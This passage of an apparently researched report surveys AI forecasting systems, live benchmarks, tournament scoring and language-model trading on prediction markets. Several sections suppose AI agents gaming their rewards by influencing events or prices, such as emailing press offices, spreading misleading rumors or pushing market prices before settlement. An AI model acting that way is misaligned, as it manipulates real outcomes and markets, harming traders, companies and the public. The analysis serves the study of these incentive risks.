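Echo is more exposed than *FutureWorld* in other ways. UniPat puts its questions, probabilities and results on a public website, though its announcement does not make clear whether it publishes the probabilities before the events resolve. UniPat is also turning the model into a commercial service and has had it trade on Polymarket. Some of Echo's questions come from Google Trends, which tracks search activity, so some could realistically be about search volume.

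The evidence that Echo's training works comes mainly from UniPat, the company behind it. EchoZ leads UniPat's own leaderboard, but its rating of 1034.2 is too close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1032.2 to mean much. UniPat also reports that EchoZ beat Polymarket's traders on 63.2% of politics questions.

Chai and colleagues describe a similar approach in more detail. They trained on 680 open questions, some from prediction markets and others that a language model wrote to resolve within three to seven days. The trained models then forecast 229 questions from ForecastBench, a live benchmark. The model's Brier score was 0.192 before reinforcement learning, compared with 0.151 for the version trained with PPO and 0.176 for the version trained with GRPO.

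The improvement depended on how they applied the rubric. In their main experiment, the model periodically summarized its findings, cleared the rest of its working text and continued from the summary, and the grader scored each stage separately. When they used PPO with a single grade for the whole attempt and no summaries, the score barely changed, from 0.198 to 0.197.

*FutureWorld* favors rewarding outcomes, while Chai and colleagues favor a rubric. Neither group trained the same model both ways, so the dispute remains open.

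### Learning through notes and new versions

Some systems learn between forecasts without changing the model's weights. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Milkyway, an agent that returns to the same open question several times. It compares its latest notes with its earlier ones to find missed evidence or overconfidence. An editing program then saves short instructions for the next visit, such as which factors to track or which sources to check. These instructions must not include predicted answers or facts about the event. *ForeDreamer* (2026) also builds its forecasting agent around a memory that changes with experience.

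After a question resolves, Milkyway's developers can use the outcome to decide which instructions to keep. If they reused those instructions on later questions, selecting them this way could favor ones that worked by influencing events, much as choosing between model versions on live scores could. But the instructions are short, readable text, so an operator could spot an instruction to contact a journalist far more easily than a similar tendency spread across a model's weights.

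Developers can also get a continuous stream of questions by replaying past news. The OpenForecaster project simulates 88 days of news, releasing 244,000 new articles to the agents in date order. An agent can learn from one simulated day to the next, but it cannot affect the events because they have already happened.

Companies that sell forecasts may unintentionally create a slower feedback loop. Lightning Rod's forecasting model, Foresight, is in its third version. Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting* reports that the company trains the model on labels derived from outcomes and tests it on live markets. If customers act on one version's forecasts and change the outcomes, those outcomes could enter the next version's training data or affect a choice between versions based on live results.

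## Tournaments and live benchmarks: their design and results

A company that sells forecasts can best show customers that its system works by doing well in a contest on events that have not happened yet. Like live training, such a contest keeps the answers from leaking to the models. The organizers do not update the models' weights, but developers and customers use the results to decide which forecasters to copy, improve or buy, so a contest could still favor forecasters that influence events.

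### How Metaculus runs its bot tournaments

Metaculus opened its first tournament for AI forecasters, or bots, in July 2024. In *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, Metaculus promised four quarterly contests, each with $30,000 in prizes and 5 to 10 new yes-or-no questions a day. The series, now called FutureEval, has three seasons a year. According to Metaculus (2026), each season has $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions, some of them numerical or multiple-choice.

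Some questions come from the main Metaculus site, so the organizers can compare the bots with the human crowd. Staff write others for the tournament. In spring 2026, bots had to predict how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. A smaller contest, MiniBench, uses software to write and resolve about 60 questions every two weeks. This gives developers faster feedback, but the results are noisier.

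Bots could copy a good forecast if they could see it, so in the 2024 contests Metaculus hid the crowd's forecast while a question was open. In spring 2026, Metaculus also hid the forecasts of the professionals it hired as a human benchmark. A bot with a search tool can still look for the same question on a prediction market, so these measures reduce copying without ruling it out.

In 2024, each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the forecast in place when it closed counted, so everyone forecast with roughly the same information. The main tournament still doesn't require bots to update their forecasts, although a separate contest with $7,500 in prizes does.

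This choice affects how an entrant could benefit from influencing events. A forecast is fixed once its question closes, which may be weeks before the event. After that, an entrant could improve its score only by moving the event towards its forecast. In a contest that allows updates, it could influence the event first and then revise its forecast.

Metaculus also has rules meant to ensure that the bots do the forecasting. It bans any "human in the loop", limits each developer to one bot that can win prizes, and requires a comment explaining the reasoning with every forecast. Its staff may inspect the code. Under its general rules, human entrants may use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions, so a human who beats the bots may also have used AI.

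Entrants can't influence Tesla's deliveries, and they probably can't influence the outcomes of most of the other questions. But one of the listed question categories is Metaculus itself. If a question were about the site's crowd forecast or number of users, entrants could affect the answer just by taking part.

### Peer scores, head-to-head scores and teams

As Astral Codex Ten points out, a forecaster's hit rate means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Metaculus avoids this problem by ranking bots on "peer scores", which compare each entrant with the others on the same question, so an easy question that everyone gets right gives nobody an advantage. For a yes-or-no question, the peer score is the entrant's log score minus the other entrants' average log score, multiplied by 100.

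The final ranking uses the sum of these scores, so answering many questions helps. In spring 2026, winstonBot's average score was good enough for the top five, but it answered only 137 of the 297 questions and finished 21st.

A head-to-head score makes the same comparison between two forecasters:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 70%. The bots score −15 if the event happens and +29 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the two groups did equally well.

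To compare bots with people, Metaculus forms a team of ten from each. On yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. In spring, the ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions, and Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on the remaining questions. If it had used the 99 shared questions instead, the team would have included bots that had merely been lucky on them.

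The table shows the bot team's average score per question. It draws on Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and on Wilson's analysis of the summer season.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
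| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

If the professionals typically assigned a 70% probability to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20 would mean that the bots assigned it 57%, and a score of −0.26 would mean that they assigned it 69.8%.

The p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times out of ten. The summer data are also consistent with a lead of several points for either side, so they don't prove that the teams are equally good. With as much variation as in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,300 shared questions to distinguish a true lead of one point from luck.

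The change since 2025 is much clearer. As late as May 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reported that the professionals had won every season by a large margin, and that every claim that bots had matched them relied on tests using questions that had already resolved. Four months later, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results.

The bots compare less well with the professionals in individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining bots improves their scores a lot. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots lowers a team's score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

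The bots and the professionals nearly tied in spring, although the professionals did better on 64% of the questions. When the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the other two types, but there were only 21 numerical questions, too few to rely on.

Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give a language model a news summary and a fixed prompt. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview and includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. None of these bots reached the top ten in the spring 2026 tournament, though at least one had in each of the five earlier tournaments. The best of them in spring 2026 used GPT-5.1. The winner, GreeneiBot2, gathers research from several news and search services and averages its forecasts over repeated runs. It also uses software that can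 operate a web browser to read the pages that will settle the question.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people, though they cannot win its prizes. The current season has a $5,000 prize pool and, according to Metaculus (2026), runs until 1 January 2027.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the Cup standings on 20 August 2026, shortly before the end of the summer season. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588. The bots cassi and manticAI were fourth and fifth, and bots held five of the top ten places. Questions still open at the time could have changed these standings. In the spring season, third place went to the AI of Preseen, a forecasting company that de Neufville works with.

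A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville now thinks they are close, mainly because an agent can do a week's research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic on the Ethiopian electoral board's website. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville still compares the Cup to an exhibition match, because it was not designed as a strict test of bots against people.

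A Cup ranking can also mislead because many people answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' simple bots ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in spring 2026, in the top 3%. But only 54 of those people had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. The bot beat everyone else but ranked 33rd among those 54, in the lower half.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

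The other main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods. ForecastBench's human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in past tournaments. Developers may submit any system, including fine-tuned models and combinations of models.

Software generates half of the questions, which the institute calls "dataset questions", by filling in templates with data from sources such as Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia, the FRED economic database and ACLED, which records armed conflicts. The institute takes the other half, the "market questions", from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A system appears on a preliminary leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and on the main one after 50 days.

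In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The one-sided p-value for its overall difference from the superforecasters was 0.41, compared with about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On dataset questions alone, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard.

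The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the superforecasters and the current systems answered different questions. To compare them, it has to adjust for how difficult the questions were. Suppose a fixed group of older models has an average Brier score of 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.11 on the 2026 ones, which suggests that the later questions were easier. Superforecasters who scored 0.10 in 2024 beat that group by 0.05. A new system that scores 0.08 in 2026 beats the group by only 0.03, so the system is the weaker forecaster despite its better raw score. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

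*The Copier Line*, a critique of the benchmark, also found that the scale of the published index had shifted. The superforecasters' score on that index fell by 4.7 points in four months because of this shift, although their adjusted score has not changed since July 2024. Readers can therefore compare systems on the same day's leaderboard, but not scores from different dates.

Another objection in the critique is that forecasters on ForecastBench may add no information to the market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none clearly beat it, so a system that only repeated the price would rank high. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the same objection and reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. It adds that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World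 Cup, need little more than a sports database. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but its objection about copying the market price is a good one.

Copying is a less plausible explanation for the FutureEval results, because the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The two comparisons have different weaknesses, but both indicate that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about current events.

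In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialized systems. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding, the research and aggregation software around a model, is worth about nine months of progress in the model.

### Foresight Arena and other live benchmarks

FutureX and Prophet Arena also test models on unresolved questions. FutureX collects its questions automatically from many websites. Prophet Arena takes them from prediction markets and also calculates what a model would have earned by betting on its forecasts.

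With all of these benchmarks, outsiders have to trust the organizer to record the forecasts honestly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, replace that trust with a public blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. Each round covers a set of yes-or-no markets on Polymarket and works as follows:

1. The agent chooses its probabilities and a secret random number. From these, its software calculates a short code, called a hash, and posts it on the blockchain before a deadline. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the hash.
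2. After the deadline, the agent posts the forecasts and the secret number. The program on the blockchain calculates the hash again and accepts the forecasts only if it matches.
3. Once the markets resolve, the program computes the scores.

Agents submit sealed forecasts before a deadline, which prevents them from copying one another or changing their forecasts later. But they reveal the forecasts as soon as the deadline passes, when the events may still be undecided, so anyone able to affect an event can read what every agent expects.

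Besides the Brier score, Foresight Arena computes an "Alpha Score", which is the market price's Brier score minus the agent's. If the market price is 60%, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the agent's Alpha Score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that copies the market price always scores zero.

The Alpha Score creates a different opportunity, however, because the program uses the price at the deadline. An agent's owner could trade on Polymarket to push that price in the wrong direction. If the true probability is 60%, moving the price from 60% to 50% raises the expected Alpha Score by 0.01 without changing the event or the forecast. Moving a busy market would be expensive, but many small markets have few traders.

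An advantage of 0.01 is also hard to distinguish from luck. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to show that an agent beats the market by 0.02, and about four times as many to show an advantage of 0.01. The results in their paper come from a simulation that uses typical scores from earlier studies, so they are better evidence about the scoring method than about the agents.

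### What the contests leave out

Models have reached parity on ordinary questions, but not on every kind of forecast people want. Many decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The researchers Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best superforecasters.

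Contests can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true. Even then, a correct forecast may not help a decision-maker, because the condition may not have caused the outcome. For example, if a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues, a forecast of "bad economy if the Democrats win" can be correct even though their victory did not harm the economy. To measure whether models can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again to see the effect.

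These gaps also matter for influence. To exploit a published forecast, a model would have to predict how people will react to it, which is a conditional question about cause and effect. A system that matches the best humans on standard tournament questions may still predict those reactions poorly.

Both people and models are also weak at forecasting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and model forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. Alexander cites this as one example of forecasters repeatedly underestimating how fast AI will advance.

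### Who sees the forecasts

The contests differ in who can see a forecast before the event is decided. None of them trains models directly on the results. *FutureWorld* does train on them, and the table includes it for comparison.

| Contest or system | Who can see a forecast before resolution | Do results feed back into training? |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | Metaculus receives it; the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts | Not automatically, but developers can revise their bots during the season |
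| Metaculus Cup | Metaculus receives it and shows visitors a combined crowd forecast | Not automatically |
| ForecastBench | The Forecasting Research Institute receives it | Not automatically, but companies can submit improved versions |
| Foresight Arena | Nobody until the deadline, then everyone | Not automatically, but each agent builds up a permanent public record |
| *FutureWorld* | The researchers' software stores it | Yes, every day |

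Influence on events is a poor explanation for the bots' recent success. A forecast from one of 274 bots gives Tesla no reason to deliver more cars, and the improvement since 2025 fits the release of better models.

The same systems also forecast outside the contests, for a larger audience. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor the state of American democracy, presents probabilities and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch on a public website in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Many of the questions are still open while the forecasts are public, and some readers may be in a position to act on the forecasts.

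### How a contest can reward influence without training anyone

Developers use tournaments to find out which bot designs work. They can enter an early version of a bot, watch its scores and improve it during the season, and MiniBench gives them a new result every two weeks. When a season ends, they keep the designs that did well. Over several seasons, this process selects for methods that lead to high scores, even without gradient-based training.

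Good methods also spread from one developer to another. Metaculus noted that the winning bot in the second quarter of 2025 was open-source, so anyone could copy it. Metaculus also asks prize winners to complete a survey about their bots and publishes the findings. Its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* covered 39 developers, 29 of them winners. Across several seasons, winning bots used about 1.7 different research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others.

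This process, like any selection by live scores, can also favor methods that change events. Suppose a developer let a bot email questions to companies' press offices, and the questions led one company to make an announcement earlier. The survey would record an extra research source and a higher score. Other developers might then copy the feature without knowing why it helped.

A plain Brier or log score rewards a forecaster for making an event more predictable even when everyone knows about it, but a peer score, which compares the forecaster with the other entrants, does so only if they fail to notice. If an event has a 50% chance of happening and every other entrant forecasts 50%, a bot that secretly raises the chance to 90% and forecasts 90% has an expected peer score of about +37 on that question. If all the other entrants noticed and also forecast 90%, everyone would score zero.

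Ranking forecasters against each other also rewards anything that makes competitors' forecasts worse. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* warns that such ranking is a zero-sum game, in which forecasters benefit from keeping good evidence and methods secret. By the same logic, an entrant could gain by spreading misleading information about a question. The required comments and surveys make secrecy harder, but they cannot show whether a developer has disclosed everything.

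Prizes for the top places also encourage forecasters to take risks. An average forecaster who reports honest probabilities will probably finish in the middle of a field of 173. Exaggerating those probabilities would worsen the forecaster's average score but raise the chance of a very high one. Some of the winners that developers imitate will therefore have won by exaggerating and getting lucky.

If a bot had made the secret change from 50% to 90% on three of the 297 spring questions, it would have gained about 110 points in total. That would have lifted the eighth-place bot to seventh, which was only 60 points ahead. But luck had a far larger effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the winner's total of 5,442 points extends more than 1,000 points in each direction. A bot would have to influence about 30 questions, a tenth of the tournament, to gain that much.

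A single season therefore does little to select for systems that influence events, and the prizes are too small to pay for much influence. Commercial pressure could be stronger. A company with a high ranking can win customers worth far more than its share of $50,000, and its track record grows every season. If it sells the same system with more tools and publishes the forecasts, the system will have more ways to affect events than it had in the tournament, and customers will keep the version that gets the best results under those conditions.

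## Trading records: language-model agents on real-money prediction markets

A developer with a good forecaster can also make money without customers, by having the model trade on prediction markets. The model has to disagree with the price and be right often enough to cover its costs, so trading is a harder test than most tournaments. It is also a less direct test because, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out, profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. Trading for profit also changes the incentive to influence events, because the gain from changing an outcome grows with the size of the bet.

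### From a probability to a trade

A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a Yes share costs 40 cents and an agent estimates the event's probability at 50%, the agent's edge is ten percentage points. By its estimate, each share is worth 50 cents, an expected return of 25% before trading costs.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, describe Raven-Agent, a program that trades on Polymarket. A language model supplies the probabilities, and fixed rules turn them into trades:

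1. The program converts each expected return into a monthly rate. A 25% return in ten days counts as 75% a month. A 50% return that takes six months counts as about 8%.
2. It ranks the possible trades by this rate and keeps the best four.
3. It sets the stake at a quarter of the amount given by the Kelly formula, which makes a trader's money grow fastest in the long run if the probabilities are right. With forecast p and price q, the stake is ¼ × (p − q)/(1 − q) × the agent's total funds. An agent with $1,000 would stake about $42 in the example. The program uses only a quarter because the forecast may be wrong.
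4. It reduces the stake if few shares are for sale, and rejects trades that would break its limits on risk.

Trading costs reduce the agent's edge. Buyers pay more for a share than sellers receive, and *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gap is often two to five cents. Exchanges may also charge fees. Large orders cost more per share because the cheapest offers run out. If 100 shares are for sale at 40 cents and the next 400 at 44 cents, an agent buying 500 pays 43.2 cents on average, and its edge falls from ten points to less than seven.

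The trading rules can matter as much as the forecasts. Wang and colleagues applied several sets of rules to the same 58 archived forecasts. Betting $10 on every forecast lost 10.7%, and betting more when the model disagreed more with the market lost 55.5%. Raven-Agent's full rules skipped some of the trades and gained 15.9%, or $131. The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always answering 50%. When a forecaster is that inaccurate, its largest disagreements with the market are often its largest mistakes. The profit comes from only 42 trades, so it is weak evidence that the rules would work again.

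### Simulated trades

Turtel and colleagues tested their trained models with a simpler rule. The simulation bought one Yes share if the model's probability was above the last Polymarket price and one No share if it was below. Each share cost one cent more than the quoted price, to allow for fees and other trading costs. Across all 1,265 test questions, trading on the combined ReMax forecasts made $52 on $433 of purchases, a 12% return, while trading on forecasts from OpenAI's o1 made $39.

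All the models in the simulation made a profit, including the one without forecasting training, even though their Brier scores were all worse than the market's. This is possible because a trader only needs a forecast that is on the same side of the market price as the true probability. Suppose an event has a 65% chance, the market price is 60 cents and the model forecasts 80%. The model's error is three times the market's, but buying Yes still earns five cents a share on average.

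If the prices had been fair and the outcomes independent, luck would have moved the total by about $14 in either direction. The $52 profit is probably not just luck, but the $13 lead over o1 could be. Almost all the profit came from questions with prices between 40% and 60%, where Turtel and colleagues found that the model won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were far from 50%, betting against the market did no better than chance. Some of the prices near 50% may have come from markets with very few traders, since the researchers excluded only questions with no trading.

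Larger bets would not reliably earn a similar return. The simulation assumes that one share is always available a cent above the last price, and that buying it does not affect the market. A real order for 10,000 shares would use up the cheap offers, and other traders might take it as a sign that the price was too low. Turtel and colleagues caution against reading the result as an estimate of profits in financial markets.

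In other simulations, models lost money. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results from Prophet Arena, which placed a hypothetical $1 bet on every market within 1,367 Kalshi events. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, about the same as the market's 0.187, but got back only 94 cents per dollar. The other four models the paper highlights got back 81 to 91 cents. Matching the market's accuracy is not enough to make a profit when each bet has costs and the model must bet even when its forecast implies no advantage.

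More recent models have not clearly done better. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a fixed rule traded on forecasts from GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models. Holding shares until the questions resolved lost about four to six cents per dollar, although the margins of error include gains of nearly 20 cents. Selling at the next forecast date lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could see the market price, the gap between its forecasts and that price shrank by about half.

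*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) makes simulation more realistic by replaying Kalshi's past buy and sell offers and charging fees. In the paper's tests, agents that ignored trading costs could lose money to fees and bad bets, while a simple program that accounted for fees remained competitive in volatile markets. But a replay cannot show how other traders would have responded to the agent's orders.

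### Trials with real money

In Prediction Arena, the most detailed public trial, Zhang and colleagues gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each model received current prices and its own recent results every 15 to 45 minutes, and could search the web, keep notes and place trades. For the last four weeks, the models also traded on Polymarket with real money.

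| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 95 | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 18 | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 127 | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 86 | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 155 | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0 | 0.00% |

On Kalshi, all the models chose from the same 29 series of markets, while on Polymarket they could search the whole exchange. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the smaller losses on Polymarket came from better choices or more favorable prices. The models also had fewer chances to lose money on Polymarket, where they made 481 trades in four weeks, compared with 2,916 in eight weeks on Kalshi.

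Four newer models traded with simulated money for three days, and their returns on Polymarket ranged from −10% to +6%. Three days is too short to judge skill. The simulation also filled every order, while the exchange often rejected the live models' orders because nobody would trade at the prices they set.

The live trial tested general-purpose models with basic tools, several months before specialized systems matched professional forecasters in Metaculus' tournament. Its losses are therefore weak evidence of how the best systems would perform now. Raven-Agent's public Polymarket account showed a profit of $53.92 after 20 predictions, far too few to establish skill.

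A much larger record comes from cryptocurrency trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,505 accounts in which language models traded users' own money for 21 days, along with a second group of agents in a different crypto market. About 43% of positions rose by at least 3% within a day, but nearly half of those still closed at a loss. The researchers also gave several leading models the same 416 trading situations and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. These agents traded on price movements, so their results are better evidence about selling decisions than about forecasting.

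### Company claims

In a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten article, Alexander reports that the founder of a forecasting startup claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He doesn't name the founder, but elsewhere in the article he describes Preseen as the company that claimed a 100,000-fold gain on Kalshi. This appears to be the same claim, although turning $35 into $2 million is a gain of about 57,000-fold. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes both founders, but the article includes no account statements or lists of trades.

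Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for a 57,000-fold gain, even allowing for survivorship bias, which arises here because people hear about the companies that made money and rarely about those that lost it. At fair prices, a trader with no skill has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, whatever the betting strategy. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, counted about 243,000 accounts that traded one type of Polymarket contract over two months. If every one of them had tried, luck would have produced at most about four such gains on average, and there are far fewer forecasting startups than accounts.

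Survivorship has a larger effect when traders have some skill and take extreme risks. If traders won 70% of even-money bets and staked everything each time, about one in 300 would win sixteen in a row, turning $35 into $2.3 million. The rest would lose everything. Conference audiences would hear only from the winner, whose record would greatly overstate the method's typical result.

The profit could also come from something other than forecasting, such as reacting to news faster than other traders. Preseen does have separate evidence of skill, since its AI placed third in the spring season of the Metaculus Cup. A convincing trading record would list every account the company had opened, with all deposits, withdrawals and trades. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so a company can prove what one account earned there, but readers must still trust that it had no losing accounts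 elsewhere.

### How profit changes the incentive

If an agent holds 10,000 Yes shares, raising the event's probability by five percentage points increases its expected payout by $500. With 100,000 shares, the increase is $5,000. A forecaster rewarded with the Brier score has much less to gain, because its reward on each question is capped. If it raised an event's probability from 50% to 55% and reported the new probability honestly, its expected score would improve by only 0.0025.

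A forecaster and a trader also benefit from different changes. Raising an event's probability from 40% to 45% makes it less predictable, which would worsen an honest forecaster's expected score, but a trader with 10,000 Yes shares would gain $500. A trader with No shares benefits from preventing the event, which may be easier than causing it.

Limits on bet size reduce the incentive. In Prediction Arena, a model could put at most 15% of its account into one market. From a $10,000 account, that buys 3,750 shares at 40 cents, so a five-cent change in price is worth about $188. But if the model makes money, the same 15% buys more shares.

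A trader can also profit without affecting the event, by selling before the question resolves. If it buys 10,000 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 45, it makes $500 before costs, whatever happens afterwards. Honest traders do this by anticipating news, but a dishonest one could push the price up with a false rumor, a misleading forecast or heavy buying, although it would then have to sell without driving the price back down. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a simulated election market to study when a wealthy trader can distort the price and for how long. In the earlier research that Dai and colleagues review, documented manipulation attempts moved prices only briefly.

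Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to maximize profit and described selling before a market resolved as one of two ways to do so. Selling early is ordinary trading, and the models' tools gave them little opportunity to mislead anyone. The researchers also considered the bets too small to move prices.

Developers have a reason to train models directly on profit, because training for accuracy can make trading results worse. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang in which this happened even though the model's predictions became more accurate. According to *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), developers already use trading rewards to fine-tune language models. As with forecasting, training on past prices and events cannot reward influence, but training on live profits could encourage models both to change events and to move prices.

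Moving prices would probably be the easier of the two to learn. If the agent buys 10,000 shares in an event with a 40% chance and holds them until it resolves, the profit has a standard deviation of about $4,900. Raising the event's probability by five points would add $500 to the expected profit, but the agent would need nearly 100 such bets before the noise in its average profit fell to that amount. If it sells early and the price typically moves by three cents in the meantime, the standard deviation is only $300, so a $500 gain from moving the price would stand out after a few trades.

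Wang and colleagues say that training at scale on live prediction markets is impractical for now because every experimental trade costs real money. It would be cheaper for a firm to give extra money to its most profitable agents. This could favor agents that influence the events they bet on, just as choosing forecasters by their live scores could.

### Has an AI agent influenced an event it had bet on?

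None of these trading studies reports an AI agent influencing an event it had bet on, and a search of research preprints found no such case. The search did not cover news reports or enforcement records, where a case might appear first.

The closest example in the research involves traders whom nobody has identified as AI. Polymarket offered contracts on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over the next five minutes. Dai and colleagues found bursts of Bitcoin trading on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds before these contracts settled. The price often partly reversed soon afterwards, which suggests someone had moved it to win the bet. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the periods with the most suspicious trading. The researchers identified these accounts by their profits, so some of the owners may have just been lucky. In August 2026, Polymarket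 began settling the contracts on an average price, taken over 60 seconds from mid-August onward, and the pattern largely disappeared.

### What regulators and exchanges require

Both Kalshi and Polymarket accept orders from software, as the trials show. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* summarizes three of the principles that regulated exchanges must follow:

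- Core Principle 3 allows an exchange to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation.
- Core Principle 4 makes the exchange responsible for preventing manipulation, price distortion and disruptions to settlement.
- Core Principle 12 requires rules that protect traders from abusive practices.

An exchange's duties include monitoring all trading in real time, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*.

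The CFTC also considers contracts especially open to manipulation if one person or a few people control the event, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. An example would be a contract on whether an executive will say a particular word in an earnings call.

In February 2026, CFTC staff reminded traders that the agency can act against fraud, manipulation and disruptive trading. Dechert notes that it can also act against people who trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Rule 180.1 prohibits manipulation and deception but does not expressly prohibit insider trading, according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*. Broadly, traders may use information that others lack unless they deceive someone or betray a confidence to get it.

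These provisions cover traders' conduct, whether a person or a program places the order. An AI assistant that read its employer's confidential email and traded on it would raise a familiar insider-trading problem. A harder case would be an agent that bought shares and then sent a company a truthful inquiry that prompted an announcement. If the operator had asked only for profit and the agent had chosen the method, it could also be hard to prove that anyone intended to manipulate the market.

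Exchanges can punish traders directly. In one case that JD Supra describes, Kalshi suspended an editor for two years and fined them $20,397.58 ($5,397.58 in profits plus a $15,000 penalty). In April 2026, CFTC chairman Selig (2026) told Congress that the agency would pursue anyone who committed fraud, manipulation or insider trading in its markets.

From 29 January 2027, a new CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This could help investigators connect accounts with the same owner. They would still need the operator's records to find out whether an AI model chose the trades and what else it did while it held the positions.

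## Field evidence: which questions a published forecast could influence

Traders can profit from changing the events they bet on, but a forecaster may change an event just by publishing a forecast. How often that could happen depends on the questions being forecast. Nearly all the field evidence comes from human forecasters, bettors and public figures, so it can show which kinds of question have outcomes that are easy to influence, but not whether an AI model would try to influence them.

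### Four conditions

A published forecast can change an event only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone who can affect the outcome sees the forecast.
2. That person cares enough about it to act differently.
3. They can act before the question resolves.
4. The outcome is close enough for their action to tip it.

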